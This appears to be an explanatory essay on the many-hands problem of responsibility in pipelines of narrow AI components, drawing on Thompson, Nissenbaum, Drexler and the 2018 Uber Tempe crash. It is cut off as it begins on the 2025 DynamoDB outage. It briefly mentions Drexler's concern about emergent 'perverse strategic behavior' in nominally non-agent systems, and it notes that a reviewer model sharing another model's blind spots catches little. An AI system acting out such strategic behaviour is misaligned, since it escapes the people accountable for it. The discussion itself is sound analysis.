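# The Problem of Many Hands in Systems of Narrow AI Components

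## What is the problem of many hands, and what is a system of narrow AI components?

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of saying who is responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described it in 1980 as a feature of modern government, and other writers have since applied it to corporations and computing. It also arises when an organisation uses a chain of AI systems, each of which does one small task and passes its output to the next. Suppose one system transcribes a doctor's dictation, another shortens the transcript into a letter, and a third translates the letter for the patient. If the patient then takes the wrong dose, several companies contributed to the mistake, and each may be able to show that its own system performed its task.

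A component, or service, is an AI system that performs one task with limited scope, input and running time. A pipeline is a set of components in which some use the outputs of others as inputs. The aggregate result is the pipeline's overall effect on the world. In the example, it is the dose the patient swallows, not the transcript, the letter or the translation.

### Thompson's statement of the problem

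Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, argued that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any one official because many officials contribute in many ways to what a state decides and does. Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, rejected moral philosophers' tendency to imagine an official who gathers the information and carries out the decision alone. He held that identifying who is morally responsible for a political outcome is difficult "even in principle", which means that better records would not always be enough.

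People usually respond to the problem of many hands in one of two ways, and Thompson thinks both distort the notion of responsibility. The hierarchical response is to blame whoever is at the top. But Thompson (2014) observed in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that a leader who "takes responsibility" for a failure typically suffers few consequences, and the search for the people who actually did something wrong often stops there.

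The collective answer is to blame the organisation, or everyone in it. Its advantages are that no individual takes unfair blame and that the organisation has the money to compensate victims and the power to reform itself. Thompson replies that individual members still bear many of the consequences, and that individual officials still have to carry out the reforms. If only the organisation is responsible, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did. Thompson does not object to fining an organisation, as long as individuals are held responsible too.

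Philosophers have long disputed whether a group can deserve blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* traces the sceptical side to Max Weber and to H. D. Lewis, who called the idea barbarous. Defenders such as Peter French answer that some things are true only of groups, as when a team loses a football game but no single player does. Most defenders, though, confine collective blame to particular kinds of group, commonly those with orderly procedures for making decisions, such as nations and corporations. In an AI pipeline, each supplier of a component is a group of this kind, but the suppliers taken together usually are not. They may never have dealt with one another, and no one is in charge of them all. The two usual answers, blaming whoever is in charge and blaming the group as a whole, are therefore harder to apply to a pipeline than to a ministry.

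Thompson's alternative is personal responsibility, which rests on a causal criterion and a volitional one. A person is responsible for an outcome insofar as their action or omission was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

Suppose a child with a nut allergy eats an almond biscuit at a school fair and ends up in hospital. A parent baked the biscuits and labelled them. A volunteer tipped them on to a shared plate and threw the label away. A teacher had promised to ask families about allergies, but forgot. The head teacher, who was away that day, announces that the responsibility is entirely hers. The parent, the volunteer and the teacher all meet the causal criterion, the teacher by omission, while the head is at most a remote cause. They differ on the volitional criterion. The parent did not know about the child and took the ordinary precaution of labelling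 the biscuits. The volunteer did not know either, but anyone who serves food to children knows what labels are for, so ignorance is a weak excuse. If the volunteer had been a pupil following a teacher's order, compulsion would have been a partial excuse.

Some of the people involved are more responsible than others, and blaming either the head or "the school" would have hidden this. Thompson allows that one official can be more responsible than another, without implying that each owes a proportionate share of compensation.

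Whether individuals can be held responsible depends heavily on how people apply the criteria. In Thompson's example of an oil spill, perhaps no individual caused the environmental harm, but it may be possible to identify people who failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. Ignorance likewise becomes a weaker excuse. An executive can be responsible without having foreseen that a particular crew would skip a particular procedure, because some patterns of fault are so common that any competent official should expect them and guard against them.

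Even so, Thompson holds that after investigators have given everyone their due share of blame, the harm can exceed everything those individuals did, added together. This may not be peculiar to many hands, since a single careless smoker who burns down a forest also does harm out of proportion to the fault. Philosophers disagree about whether many-handed cases ever leave a responsibility void, an outcome for which none of the contributors is responsible. Thompson's later work, including *Designing Responsibility* (2017), turns towards responsibility for how organisations are designed.

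### Four senses of "responsible"

The word "responsible" covers several different things, and arguments about AI often slide from one to another.

- Causal responsibility means having brought something about. A frost can be causally responsible for a burst pipe.
- Backward-looking responsibility means being the proper target of blame, or of a demand for explanation, for something that has happened.
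- Forward-looking responsibility is a duty, attached to a person or role, to see that something goes well. The teacher had it from the moment of promising to ask about allergies.
- Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty, and it may or may not depend on fault.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* makes the same division between backward-looking and forward-looking responsibility, and warns that moral responsibility overlaps in ordinary use with liability and causality. It lists three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. These are Thompson's criteria, with the volitional one split into knowledge and freedom.

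The problem of many hands most directly threatens backward-looking responsibility. These cases usually have many causes, which may be hard to trace, but tracing them is a factual inquiry. Forward-looking responsibility is safer in theory, since an organisation can give someone a duty before anything goes wrong. In practice it suffers too because, as Thompson points out, nobody is likely to act on a failure for which no one, or everyone, is responsible.

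Under strict liability, a court can order a company to compensate a victim without proof of fault. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, favour this for harms that many hands produce, because it moves the cost of bad luck from victims to whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. They also insist that being liable, which means compensating the victim, differs from being accountable, which means answering for the harm. A hospital could pay the patient in full without anyone learning how the wrong dose got into the letter.

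Cooper and colleagues borrow an account of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a court, a regulator or a journalist, can ask questions, pass judgment and sometimes ensure that the actor is sanctioned. The actor may be a wealthy company, or an officer whose position makes it possible to give an explanation, even if someone else is more at fault. The owner of an aggregate result is the person or organisation that must answer for it in this sense.

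### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's problem to computing. She feared that in a society dependent on computers, nobody would take responsibility for a growing number of harms, sometimes out of evasion and sometimes out of honest confusion. She adopted the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that blame requires both causation and fault, and described four barriers to establishing them or acting on them. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later re-examined these barriers for machine learning.

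Many hands is the barrier that hides what caused a harm, and Nissenbaum found it at several levels of a computer system. In companies that produce software, no single person makes all the development decisions. Separate groups write separate modules and often add modules from outside. The finished system depends on other systems, which may be unreliable or incompatible with it. When a physical machine does harm, the cause may lie in the code, the hardware or the interface between them.

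The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, shows most of this. It massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing lists software errors, inadequate testing, bad interface design, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports as contributing factors. One operator testified to having grown used to cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, concluded that it was hard to blame any single person, since one person's negligence might not have been fatal without the other failures. Under Thompson's criteria, though, many of these people were still culpable, because they could have acted differently.

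Bugs become a barrier to accountability when programmers and their customers regard errors as natural hazards of any large program, because an error then stops looking like something a person did wrong. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because a statistical model will make some mistakes however carefully people build it. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with a tested accuracy of 94 per cent. Its developers can describe each missed tumour as part of the expected error. If a patient rejects that explanation, the developers can call the miss a bug.

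Nissenbaum called the next barrier the computer as scapegoat. Computers now do tasks that people in positions of responsibility used to do, so people are tempted to blame the machine as they would have blamed the person. She compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, because the bullet is part of the cause but has no intentions. The remaining barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but disclaim liability for them in licences and terms of service, so a party at fault may never be held accountable.

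More people work on a single component now than in 1996. Some choose the data and decide what the model should learn, others train it and pick the best version, and others monitor it in use. Many developers start from a model that another company has already trained. Cooper and colleagues call this a recursive turn in the problem, because a part of the system is already the work of many hands before anyone installs it. A pipeline adds the people who chose the components and connected them. The harm may come from those connections, and the closest precedent for this is Nissenbaum's remarks about software that depends on other software.

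Cooper and colleagues are fairly hopeful about tracing harms back through pre-trained models, and consider this a technical challenge that people can meet. Their view is compatible with Thompson's claim that the difficulty exists "even in principle", because tracing establishes what each contribution did. Thompson's difficulty can remain even after a perfect trace, if every contribution turns out to have been small or excusable.

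### Drexler's model of AI services

An AI system made of narrow parts could in principle do everything that people expect of a single powerful one. Eric Drexler develops this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), where he proposes a model called comprehensive AI services. In this model, general ability lies in an expanding stock of services, including the service of developing new ones. Drexler writes that this general capacity "is not itself a thing or an agent". He proposed the model as an alternative to the common assumption that very capable AI would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI) acting as one agent with its own goals.

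In Drexler's usage, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Services typically deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times. His standard example is translation, in which the system takes in text, returns the translated text, and is then finished. A good translator may need to know a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology, but it applies that knowledge only to translating. "Narrow" therefore describes the system's task, not how much it knows.

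Large services come from combining smaller ones. Drexler expects translation, theorem proving, aircraft design and computer security to be substantially separate systems, each serving its own clients and using narrower services to do so. He treats coordination as one more service, supplied by providers whose job is "aggregating and coordinating other service providers". Engineers call such software an orchestrator. It assigns tasks to components and passes results between them.

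An orchestrator can do that job faultlessly without checking whether the combined result makes sense. The integrating function is the separate task of checking components against one another and adjusting them to fit together. Several components and people could share this task, since Drexler's list of useful services includes criticism, testing before deployment and assessment afterwards. It could also be done by an integrating agent, which is a single human, organisation or AI system that can see the whole system and has the power to change it.

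Drexler takes the design principles from ordinary software engineering, especially modularity and abstraction. Engineers divide a system by function and then separate what each part does from how it does it, so a client can use a service without knowing how it works. He argues that a system can be transparent as a whole even if its components are opaque, since people can control what resources each component has and which channels it communicates through. Records of what passed between components help to assign responsibility by establishing causes, but suppliers who know nothing about how each other's components work can plead ignorance, often truthfully. The strength of that excuse depends on whether a competent supplier should have expected problems where the components connect, as Thompson's executive should have expected that some crews skip procedures.

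Drexler expected conventional failures and abuse of AI services to arrive sooner than most people supposed, perhaps in more acute forms. He held that the problematic kinds of emergent behaviour (behaviour of a whole system that its parts do not show separately) differ from the classic risks of AGI, and that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour need further study. He also wanted research into how evolutionary pressures might produce "perverse strategic behavior" in systems that are nominally not agents. In the case of the patient given the wrong dose, the harm requires only three ordinary services and a mistake that none of them had the task of catching. Each service by definition works for a client, but that does not settle who must answer when the services together do harm.

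The AI systems that companies deploy in 2026 resemble Drexler's picture more in how they are organised than in their components. Many components are general-purpose models that a developer has given a narrow role through instructions, extra training or limits on what they can read and do. Some work for hours on tasks much more open-ended than translating a page. Two components with different names may also be the same model, with the same blind spots.

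Two questions remain about any such pipeline. The first is who answers for the aggregate result when each supplier can point to a component that did its task. The second is whether whoever answers for it must be an integrating agent, or whether a person or organisation can answer for the whole while the integration work stays divided among many.

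## What happened to responsibility after the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe?

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Vasquez is the only person a court has punished for the death.

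The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records and published the results in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its driving system, a pipeline of sensors and software. Radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) detected objects around the car. Perception software combined their signals and classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". Prediction software estimated where the object would go next, and planning software set the car's speed and steering to avoid it. One company had put nearly all of this together, so it should have been easier to determine who was responsible for the result than in a pipeline with many suppliers.

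### The last 5.6 seconds

Radar first detected Herzberg when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. She was walking across the road from the left, and the car was in the right-hand lane.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (unchanged) | Along the lane to the car's left |
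| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (unchanged) | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The prediction software relied on an object's class and the positions where the sensors had already detected it. Whenever Herzberg's class changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and that an "other" object would stay where it was. Neither assumption fits a person walking across the road. The system therefore tracked her for more than four seconds without predicting that she would enter the car's path.

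At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planning software produced a route around the pedestrian to the right. At 1.2 seconds, that route was no longer possible, and the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency, in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed.

Uber had designed the car to hold off braking for one second at this point. It told investigators it was worried that the software might detect hazards that weren't there and make the car manoeuvre violently for no reason. The delay, known as action suppression, gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over, but no alarm sounded when it began.

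After that second, the software could brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this would prevent the collision, not if it would just make the impact less severe. Braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the car sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow down gradually. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 mph, and she braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

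The car would probably have hit Herzberg even without the one-second delay. Under Uber's limits, braking took 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum, and only 1.2 seconds remained. Braking immediately would have reduced the speed of the impact, but the best chance of avoiding it had passed while the software was still predicting that she would stay out of the way.

### What each component was for

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, and the driving system recorded no faults during the trip. The perception software made a mistake by never classifying her as a pedestrian, but the prediction software followed its rules for the classes it received, and the braking software followed its rules for emergencies. The crash is therefore not a pure case of harm from components that all did their tasks correctly. However, the NTSB regarded classification as difficult for any automated driving system,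 and held that developers should expect classification errors and protect against them.

No component had the task of checking whether an object, regardless of its class, was moving steadily towards the car's lane. The perception software identified objects, and the prediction software worked out where objects of that kind usually go. The system had the object's earlier positions, but the prediction software stopped using them each time the object's class changed. Uber later changed the software to keep using earlier positions after a change of class, and to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Because that version also classified her correctly, the simulation does not show how much keeping earlier positions would have helped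 on its own.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both were switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Fortune (2019) reported investigators' early finding that the car's automated braking had been disabled to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The investigators' final report described two separate decisions. Uber limited its own system's braking because it feared false alarms. Volvo's system was off because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and because the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands from the two systems.

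Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, gave its results some support. A standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it. By December 2018 Uber and Volvo had solved both compatibility problems, and Volvo's system stayed on during Uber's tests.

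### The people involved

The NTSB investigates causes and does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in suits for damages. Even so, its findings provide much of the information Thompson's criteria require about who contributed to the death and what they knew or should have known.

The developers of the perception and prediction software had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people do this. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had encountered such pedestrians, and its training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for them. The NTSB concluded that Uber, as a company, had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated. The NTSB did not establish which developers knew what the trainers knew.

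The people who set the braking policy had a better excuse for delaying braking than for limiting its force. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be reasonable in an experimental system that produces false alarms, but it found that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable made testing on public roads more dangerous.

Uber's self-driving group had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also handled safety, without experience in safety management. In autumn 2017 the group went from two operators in each car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. When they did, usually after someone had reported a problem, they found violations. Between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, dismissed nine and retrained the others. Managers therefore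 knew that operators used phones at the wheel, a common fault of the kind Thompson expects a competent official to guard against.

Each of these decisions left more to the operator. The braking policy relied on her to act in an emergency, switching off Volvo's system removed a backup, and the staffing change removed a colleague who might have noticed the danger or told her to put the phone away. Someone needed to check whether the remaining safeguards were enough together. That check was part of the integrating function, which Uber had given to a manager who was not equipped for it.

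While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Her final glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted five. Records from a streaming service showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet on which operators noted unusual events, but its records showed that she had not touched it for about 19 minutes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin a response that would have prevented the crash.

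Volvo sold Uber a car with working emergency braking and made it possible for Uber to switch that feature off. Uber chose to test without it. The NTSB did not criticise Volvo in any of its 19 findings.

Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission or show how they would manage the risks before testing cars with an operator inside. The NTSB listed the state's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor. It also criticised the federal road safety regulator, which invited developers to submit safety reports but neither required nor assessed them. Herzberg's own conduct was another contributing factor, since she was crossing illegally and had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood.

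The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Attributing them to culture is a form of the collective answer that Thompson criticises. It may well be accurate, but it does not identify who decided to remove the second operator or who left the videos unwatched.

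### Who answered for the death

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within eleven days, which according to Reuters (2018) ended a potential legal battle. Vanian (2018), in *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*, reported that the family's lawyer did not reveal the terms. The settlement meant that their claims would not lead to a trial in which Uber's engineers and managers might have had to testify.

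Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test in the state eight days after the crash. Uber had already stopped its tests everywhere. It resumed them in Pittsburgh that December, with two operators in each car and a top speed of 25 mph.

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, had previously worked with Uber. Because of this conflict of interest, they passed the decision on criminal charges to Yavapai County. Sheila Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons and did not discuss whether any of Uber's managers or engineers might be liable as individuals. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

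A Maricopa County grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in August 2020. DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reported that she pleaded not guilty. In a press release quoted in KTAR's *Woman indicted in Tempe self-driving Uber accident that killed pedestrian*, the county attorney, Allister Adel, presented the case as one of distracted driving, an issue "of great importance in our community". That description fits Vasquez's conduct but leaves out how Uber had made her the last safeguard.

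The case ended in July 2023, more than five years after the crash, when Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). The original charge carried at least a year in prison, according to the Phoenix television station ABC15. Under the plea agreement, her offence could become a misdemeanour once she completed probation.

### The moral crumple zone

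A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) argued that a human operator can protect an automated system in a similar way. When the system fails, the nearest person bears the moral and legal responsibility, even if that person had little control over the system. The technology and the people who designed and managed it keep their reputations.

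Elish developed the idea from two older accidents. During the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off emergency pumps because the control room displayed misleading information about the cooling water. Before Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, its autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, poorly prepared by years of monitoring automated aircraft, mishandled the situation. In both cases, early news coverage focused on human error, meaning errors by the operators rather than the designers.

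Elish does not claim that this always happens. After the Therac-25 radiation overdoses, blame went mainly to the manufacturer. The operators could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned unless patients complained of pain, and investigators had months to study the errors before the accidents became widely known. She expects moral crumple zones to form most readily immediately after a highly publicised accident, when media coverage strongly influences whom the public holds responsible.

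The response to the Tempe crash followed this pattern. Within days, television stations were repeatedly airing video of Vasquez looking down, and the local police chief had told a newspaper that Uber would probably not be at fault. Elish published before the NTSB's final report, when it was still uncertain whether Vasquez had been looking at a phone or at the tablet. Elish questioned whether a company should give anyone the job of watching an automated car and taking over at the last moment.

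Research on attention supports her doubts. People are poor at monitoring automation, and they get worse as it becomes more reliable, a tendency called automation complacency. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of complacency and found that Uber had not taken adequate measures against it.

Vasquez's conduct nevertheless fits Elish's definition badly. The operators at Three Mile Island acted on misleading information, and the Air France pilots faced confusing alarms. Vasquez had a clear view of the road and could have overridden the software immediately by braking. She also knew that Uber prohibited phones. The NTSB described an earlier glance of 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road, as deliberate. Complacency explains why an operator's attention drifts after an hour of uneventful driving, and it is a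 good excuse for a slow reaction, but a much weaker one for starting a television programme before the drive and leaving it on.

Vasquez deserved blame for her part. Elish's idea better explains why the blame stopped with her. Uber had designed a system in which an operator's inattention could kill someone, knew that some operators were inattentive, and had reduced the number of people in the car. These facts make Uber's managers more culpable without making Vasquez innocent. Uber was only partly protected in the way Elish describes, because the NTSB criticised it publicly and at length, but only Vasquez was held responsible in the criminal courts.

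### Was there a responsibility void?

There would be a responsibility void only if everyone who contributed had a good excuse, and several people did not. Vasquez could have watched the road. Uber's managers could have kept two operators in each car or checked the videos, and before the crash they already had evidence of phone use. Whoever approved the braking policy could have allowed the car to brake hard to reduce an impact, as Uber did afterwards. By Thompson's criteria, these people partly caused the death, and neither ignorance nor compulsion excuses them.

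In Tempe, then, there were people responsible for the crash, but prosecutors did not pursue most of them. Polk may still have been right about the criminal law, since a manager can be at fault without having committed a provable crime. It is impossible to judge her decision without knowing her reasons. No court ever required Uber to justify its decisions, although the company paid the family and explained itself to the NTSB, which could criticise it but not punish it.

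As of 2026, many automated cars carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, so there is no operator to blame. Some lawmakers have assigned responsibility to companies in advance. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government is bringing into force in stages, makes an authorised company responsible for how a car behaves while it drives itself, and protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for the way it drives. Injury claims still depend largely on ordinary negligence and product liability law.

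## How can components that each work as specified produce a harmful or incoherent result?

The Tempe crash involved a mistake inside one component, but a pipeline can also do harm when every component meets its specification (the requirements for its own task). The cause is then how the components fit together, which tests of individual components do not measure.

### Small errors that add up

A specification for an AI component usually allows some errors. Suppose a hospital's letter system has six stages, and each is right in 98 per cent of cases, as its supplier promised. If the errors are independent, all six stages are right in 0.98⁶, or about 88.6 per cent, of cases, so more than one letter in nine contains an error. To get 98 per cent of letters right, each stage would have to be right about 99.66 per cent of the time.

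The share of correct letters depends on whether the stages fail on the same ones. If all six stages fail on the same recordings, perhaps because the doctor mumbled, 98 per cent of the letters are correct, compared with 88 per cent if no two stages ever fail on the same letter. Overlapping errors spoil fewer letters, but they may repeatedly affect the same people, such as the patients of a doctor whose accent every component handles badly.

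Overlap also makes checking less useful. Suppose a stage is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, and a second model reviews its work and misses one error in 50. If the misses are independent of the kind of error, 0.04 per cent of cases will still be wrong after review. But a reviewer with the same blind spots as the stage it reviews might catch nothing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often agree when both are wrong, and that the errors of more accurate models are more correlated. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) state that when two models both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

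Multiplying the success rates also assumes that later stages repair no earlier mistakes, and in practice they repair few. Barrak, in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025), tested a pipeline in which one language model planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. Depending on the model, the later stages corrected about 1 to 10 per cent of the errors they received. They also spoiled 0.25 to 1.9 per cent of the correct outputs.

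A check at the end of the pipeline may come too late to catch false claims. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studied pipelines in which each agent receives only the text the previous one wrote, without the source documents. When nothing checked them, 60.7 per cent of false claims survived, and 58.4 per cent survived a check at the end. By then, earlier stages had rewritten the material so much that the reviewer no longer had the information it needed to test the original claim.

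### Fair tests, unfair result

Suppose an employer gives applicants a coding test and a writing test. Half of group A and half of group B pass each test, so each test is fair by the common standard that groups should pass at equal rates. In group A, the same people pass both tests, while in group B, everyone who passes one fails the other.

| | Pass coding | Pass writing | Pass both | Pass at least one |
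|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Group B | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

Suppose two hiring tests each pass half of group A and half of group B. In group A, the same people pass both tests, while in group B, everyone passes exactly one. An employer who requires both passes hires half of group A and nobody from group B. If one pass is enough, the employer hires half of group A and everyone from group B. Neither test company could find the problem in its own results, which show equal pass rates for the two groups.

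*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) gives the condition that this example violates. Let p be a person's chance of passing the coding test and q their chance of passing the writing test. If any randomness in the tests is independent, the person's chance of passing both is pq. The combination is fair only if the average of pq is the same among equally qualified members of each group. Equal averages of p and equal averages of q do not guarantee this. In the example, the average of pq is one half in group A and zero in group B. The same condition applies to passing at least one test, because the chance of that is p + q − pq.

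Their more general results concern individual fairness, which requires people who are similar for the purpose of a task to have similar chances of a given outcome. Two people's chances may differ by no more than the distance between them, measured on a scale suited to the task. Dwork and Ilvento proved that for any two tasks on which people differ, there are classifiers that are each individually fair on their own but unfair when they compete for the same people.

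Online advertisers can each treat people fairly for their own purposes and still, together, show a job advert unequally to equally qualified people. Suppose a web page has room for one advert, and a grocery company outbids a recruiter whenever both want the space. The recruiter bids 80 per cent of the time for each of two equally qualified engineers. The grocery company bids 75 per cent of the time for the first engineer and 25 per cent for the second, because they differ in how interested they are in grocery delivery. The first engineer therefore sees the job advert 20 per cent of the time (0.25 × 0.8), and the second sees it 60 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.8).

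The theorem holds whatever rule the website uses when both companies bid, but it shows only that some combinations are unfair. Dwork and Ilvento also offer a remedy, in which the website picks one advertiser at random, without regard to who is looking at the page, and shows the advert only if that advertiser wants to reach the person. Neither company has to change its classifier, but the website shows fewer adverts. They also found that components that look unfair alone can combine into a fair system, so testing components separately can raise false alarms as well as miss real problems.

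When each stage of a process is fair, the whole process is sometimes fair too. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) examined hiring in two stages, an interview decision and then a job offer. If each stage gives people who would do the job well the same chance whichever group they belong to, so does the whole process. But whoever chooses the interviewees usually has only a CV to go on. Suppose 80 per cent of the good workers in group A have good CVs, but only 40 per cent of those in group B do, because fewer of them had advice on writing one. A screening service that passes every good CV and rejects the rest treats good CVs equally, but it lets through twice the proportion of good workers from group A as from group B. The people who make the offers cannot correct this, because they never meet the rejected applicants.

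### Improvements that make the whole worse

A component trained on the outputs of another adapts to the other's errors. If a thermometer always reads two degrees low, a heating controller trained on its readings will learn to allow for this. Repairing the thermometer then leaves the room two degrees too cold until someone retrains the controller.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that improving one model can make a later model worse, even after engineers retrain the later model on the first model's new outputs. They call such improvements self-defeating.

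Upgrading one component can make the whole system worse by removing useful information. Suppose a factory buys inspection models from two suppliers, Northern and Southern. Northern's model misses 20 per cent of faulty parts, and Southern's misses a different 10 per cent. Neither raises false alarms. The factory rejects any part that either model flags, so it catches every fault. Northern then switches to the same model as Southern. Its miss rate halves, but both suppliers' models now miss the same parts, and 10 per cent of faulty parts get through. The factory cannot catch them by retraining the final stage that combines the two outputs, because nothing in those outputs distinguishes the missed parts from good ones.

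Wu and colleagues tested a system that a self-driving car might use. One model compared images from a pair of cameras to estimate distances, and separate models used its results to detect cars and pedestrians. The researchers replaced the distance model with a version trained towards a different target, and its average error, measured by the shift between the two images, fell from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained the detectors, but one car detector's score still fell from 39.91 to 38.75 and another's from 33.64 to 32.78 (higher is better). The new distance model had a lower average error because it was better for nearby objects, but it was worse for distant ones, and most cars in the images were fairly far away.

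Upgrading the distance model had mixed results for pedestrian detection. One detector's score fell from 34.42 to 27.64, while another's hardly changed. The researchers had scored only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the distance estimates had become more accurate, so the scores should have risen. But the detectors had also trained on pedestrians farther away, whose data were now probably noisier. When the researchers trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the new distance model raised the worst-affected detector's score from 30.53 to 34.20. The earlier drop came from combining the upgrade with a choice of training data that had caused no problems before.

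The losses in car detection were small and come from one dataset, but they show that a supplier's better test score does not guarantee better results for its customers. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) tested systems that detect faked medical images and revise themselves while in use. One version accepted seven changes at once, each safe by itself. Together, they left it recognising 94 per cent of real images but only 72 per cent of fakes. It had previously been better at recognising fakes, and ten more rounds of revision did not restore that balance.

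### Correct answers that conflict

Two components can give contradictory answers without either being wrong. Suppose an insurer's renewal service counts a customer as active until the policy's end date, but its claims service counts a customer as active only while payments are up to date. A customer who has missed a payment may receive a renewal offer and a rejected claim on the same morning. Even if the services shared a definition, they could give different answers because one read the customer's record before a payment arrived and the other read it afterwards. Testing each service against its own specification would not reveal the conflict; someone has to compare their answers. Majority votes can also produce contradictory results, even when each voter's judgments are consistent.

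An accurate message can also mislead if it leaves something out. Reid and colleagues imagine a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on the request accurately, but it doesn't include a departure airport or a class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the contractor, like most of the company's travellers, is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which components exchange forms with required fields instead of free text. An empty field for the departure airport would then make the booking agent stop and ask.

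### The 2025 Amazon outage

Two sensible procedures can cause harm together if their timing is wrong. Engineers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process reaches a certain step first. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, published by Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes how a race condition disabled DynamoDB in AWS's northern Virginia region on the night of 19 October 2025. AWS is Amazon's cloud-computing business, and DynamoDB is a database service that many of its other services depend on. The software involved was conventional automation, not AI.

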